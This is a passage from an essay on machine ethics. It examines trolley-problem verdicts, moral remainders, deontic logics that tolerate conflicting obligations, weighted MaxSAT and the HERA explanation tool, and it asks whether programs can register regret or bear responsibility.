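This fits the prediction, and the two differences involving the boat were statistically significant. Participants then used a slider to rate how much harder their chosen case was, and these ratings did not differ significantly. The study is also small, and only one of its stories has a victim who would have died anyway. Throwing a man overboard involves personal force, which might have made the boat case seem harder, but the instruction to save lives may have discouraged participants from giving that force much weight.

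Kuhnert and colleagues gave the hijacked plane case the same structure as the boat case, since the passengers will die whether or not the military shoots the plane down. They did not test it on participants. Germany's Constitutional Court considered this situation. Someone who agrees with the court that the state may not shoot may find the decision easy for the opposite reason, or may find it agonising.

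A programmer could still add a second output that shows whether the two principles conflict. This would sometimes show the user that a verdict trades one person's loss for another's gain, but it wouldn't measure how difficult any particular person finds the choice.

### The duty that remains

Suppose the passer-by throws the switch and the workman dies. The formula "S and not M" classifies this as permissible, just as it would if the side track were empty. Yet we would expect the passer-by to react very differently in the two cases, and would probably think badly of him if he were equally cheerful after both.

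Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that conflicting obligations resemble conflicting desires, rather than conflicting beliefs, in one respect. Someone who discovers that two of his beliefs can't both be true has a reason to give one up, and need not regret losing it. But when he can't satisfy two desires together, the one he gives up may survive as regret. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he decides for the best, her claim on him doesn't disappear. Philosophers call what is left of such a claim a moral remainder, and it may give the agent reason to feel regret, apologise or make amends.

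Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American philosopher and logician, argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that such conflicts don't show that a moral code is inconsistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results. But some deals never produce such a pair, so players can finish the game without breaking either rule. Marcus called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. By that standard, "save the five" and "do not kill the one" are consistent, although nobody on the footbridge can obey both.

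She also concluded that, because dilemmas can be real, we should organise our lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise. For a railway, this might mean better brakes or a warning system for track workers. A verdict of "permissible" gives the company no reason to install either, because it suggests that nothing went wrong.

A critic can accept that regret is appropriate and still deny that the agent broke a duty. Williams later described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something a bystander would not, and we would find it strange if he didn't, but he has done nothing wrong. The passer-by's regret could be of this kind. It shows that the death matters to him as something he did, but it doesn't prove that he had two obligations at the switch.

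### Two obligations in one logic

For someone who does believe in conflicting obligations, standard deontic logic is the wrong tool. Let F be "the agent saves the five" and N "the agent does not kill the man". On the footbridge the agent can save the five only by killing the man, so N rules out F. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. O(F): the agent ought to save the five.
2. O(N): the agent ought not to kill the man.
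3. Necessarily, if N, then not F.
4. O(not F), from 2 and 3, because whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory.
5. O(F) and O(not F), from 1 and 4.

The last line contradicts the theorem behind Wright's stop-sign example, that nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

Dropping this theorem is not enough. Standard deontic logic also combines obligations, so O(F) and O(not F) together give O(F and not F). In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every act then becomes obligatory.

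To solve this, Williams rejected the step that combines the obligations. The agent ought to save the five and ought not to kill the man, but it is false that he ought to do both, since he can't. In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a logic that allows conflicting obligations, and Horty later connected it with default logic.

A simple version of the idea looks for the largest sets of duties that the agent can fulfil together. On the footbridge there are two, one containing only F and one containing only N. An act is obligatory if at least one set implies it. O(F) and O(N) are then both true, but O(F and N) is not, because no set contains both duties. A more cautious version counts an act as obligatory only if every set implies it. This gives O(F or N), so the agent must fulfil at least one of the duties. That would forbid him, for instance, to push the man without stopping the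 trolley, so that all six died.

These logics can record the conflict and the duty the agent left unfulfilled. A programmer can add a rule that the agent ought to make amends to the family if he kills the man. This rule would represent one practical consequence of a moral remainder.

### A proposal to treat the choice as tragic

Sommaggio and Marchiori (2020), in *Moral Dilemmas in the A.I. Era*, reject the search for one right answer and want the "tragic" character of dilemmas to guide how people and self-driving cars approach them. They say in one place that moral problems can't be resolved and in another that dilemmas can be solved, which is hard to reconcile. They seem to mean that a society can settle on an answer through an acceptable process but must revise it as the society changes.

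They suggest doing the calculation with weighted MaxSAT, a method for handling requirements that can't all be met. A programmer writes each requirement as a Boolean formula and gives it a weight. The solver finds the option whose broken requirements have the smallest total weight.

Sommaggio and Marchiori give the decision about intervening a weight of 5 and each net life saved a weight of 1. Throwing the switch saves a net four lives, and they conclude that it is the better option. This follows if the requirement is that the agent should intervene. But if the requirement is that he should not kill, throwing the switch is the worse option under the same weights, because breaking the requirement loses 5 points and letting the five die loses only 4. The two sides disagree about which requirement applies, and the example doesn't settle that. Sommaggio and Marchiori acknowledge that the method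 becomes harder to use with more principles, and that it may not be the best way to represent such a complex problem.

The method could preserve more of the conflict than these formalisations do. A solver can report which option it chose and which requirements that option breaks. "Throw the switch, breaking the requirement not to kill" is more informative than "permissible". But this still treats the broken requirement as a penalty to be minimised, and an agent who has incurred the smallest possible penalty might conclude that he has nothing to regret, which Williams would dispute.

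### What a "yes" says about someone's reasons

Someone may approve of pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five because he cares equally about all six, or because he doesn't much mind killing someone. Psychologists often call the answer "utilitarian" in either case.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four studies, published in 2015 as *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*. People who approved more sacrifices tended to have more psychopathic traits and more tolerance for clearly unethical conduct in business. They gave less to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole, and agreed more that it is rational to act only in one's own interest. In the last two studies, approving sacrifices was unrelated to views more characteristic of utilitarianism, such as that people should make sacrifices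 to help distant strangers in need. This held even when the researchers controlled for antisocial attitudes.

The findings are correlations, so they don't show that any particular person who says "yes" is callous. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) compared dilemmas in which harm produces the best outcome with others in which it doesn't. Someone who approves of harm in both probably has few objections to harm, but someone who approves only when it saves more people is paying attention to the outcome. They concluded that approving of sacrifice partly reflects concern for the greater good. They also found that philosophers with consequentialist views approved of more sacrifices.

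In the same year, Kahane, Everett and colleagues proposed measuring willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others separately from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. The two are only weakly related in the general public. A program trained on trolley verdicts might therefore learn the willingness to harm without the impartial concern, and the omission would not be visible in the training data.

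Approving a sacrifice in a hypothetical dilemma may not predict making one. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets showed participants a cage with five mice and another with one. A machine was about to give the five a painful but harmless shock, unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants were not told this. 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group, who only imagined the situation, said they would. Participants' answers to trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision, such as how uncomfortable it made them.

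Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, so the experiment can't show what people would do at a real switch. Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that trolley dilemmas are most useful for studying how people think, and that researchers never designed them mainly to predict behaviour. That is a fair defence of the dilemmas as a psychological tool, but it gives less support to using the verdicts as a record of how people would act.

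### What a richer formalism can put back

A programmer can recover several of these losses by asking for more than a yes or no. A weighted model can express degrees of approval, probabilities can represent doubts about the facts or the agent's intentions, and logics that tolerate conflict can record both duties. A machine can still store all of these outputs as finite strings of bits, so these losses come from a particular yes-or-no rule, not from formalisation in general.

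Lindner and Möllney show that a program can also give reasons for its verdict. Their extension to HERA searches the formula for facts that are sufficient for the verdict and facts that are necessary for it. For example, with one person on each track and a principle that forbids causing harm, it can report that refraining is permissible because refraining does not cause the first person's death. But if pulling the lever kills two people, either death is enough to make pulling it impermissible, so neither is necessary, and the program can't single out one fact that is both. Explaining a verdict under double effect also took several minutes on an ordinary computer.

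These explanations show how the program reached its verdict, which is useful for finding errors, but they don't explain why causing a death should count against an act. Lindner and Möllney recognise that a listener might ask this, and leave open how the program should answer. They also cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. It would be strange to tell the friend "I visit you, because visiting is not bad", even if that correctly stated why a principle permitted the visit. A good friend comes because he cares. A programmer could have the machine print "because I care about you", but that would be true only if the machine did care, and this difficulty is behind the argument about acting for the right reasons.

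A program can set a variable called "regret" to true whenever the agent breaks a duty, and can advise him to visit the workman's family. This may be good advice for a human who threw the switch, and he can feel the regret himself. But if the machine threw it, setting the variable does not show that anyone regrets the death.

Responsibility is partly easier to establish, because a log can record who wrote the rule, who chose the weights and which event caused the collision. An inquiry could use the log to find out what happened, but people would still have to decide whether the programmer, the railway company or somebody else should answer to the workman's family.
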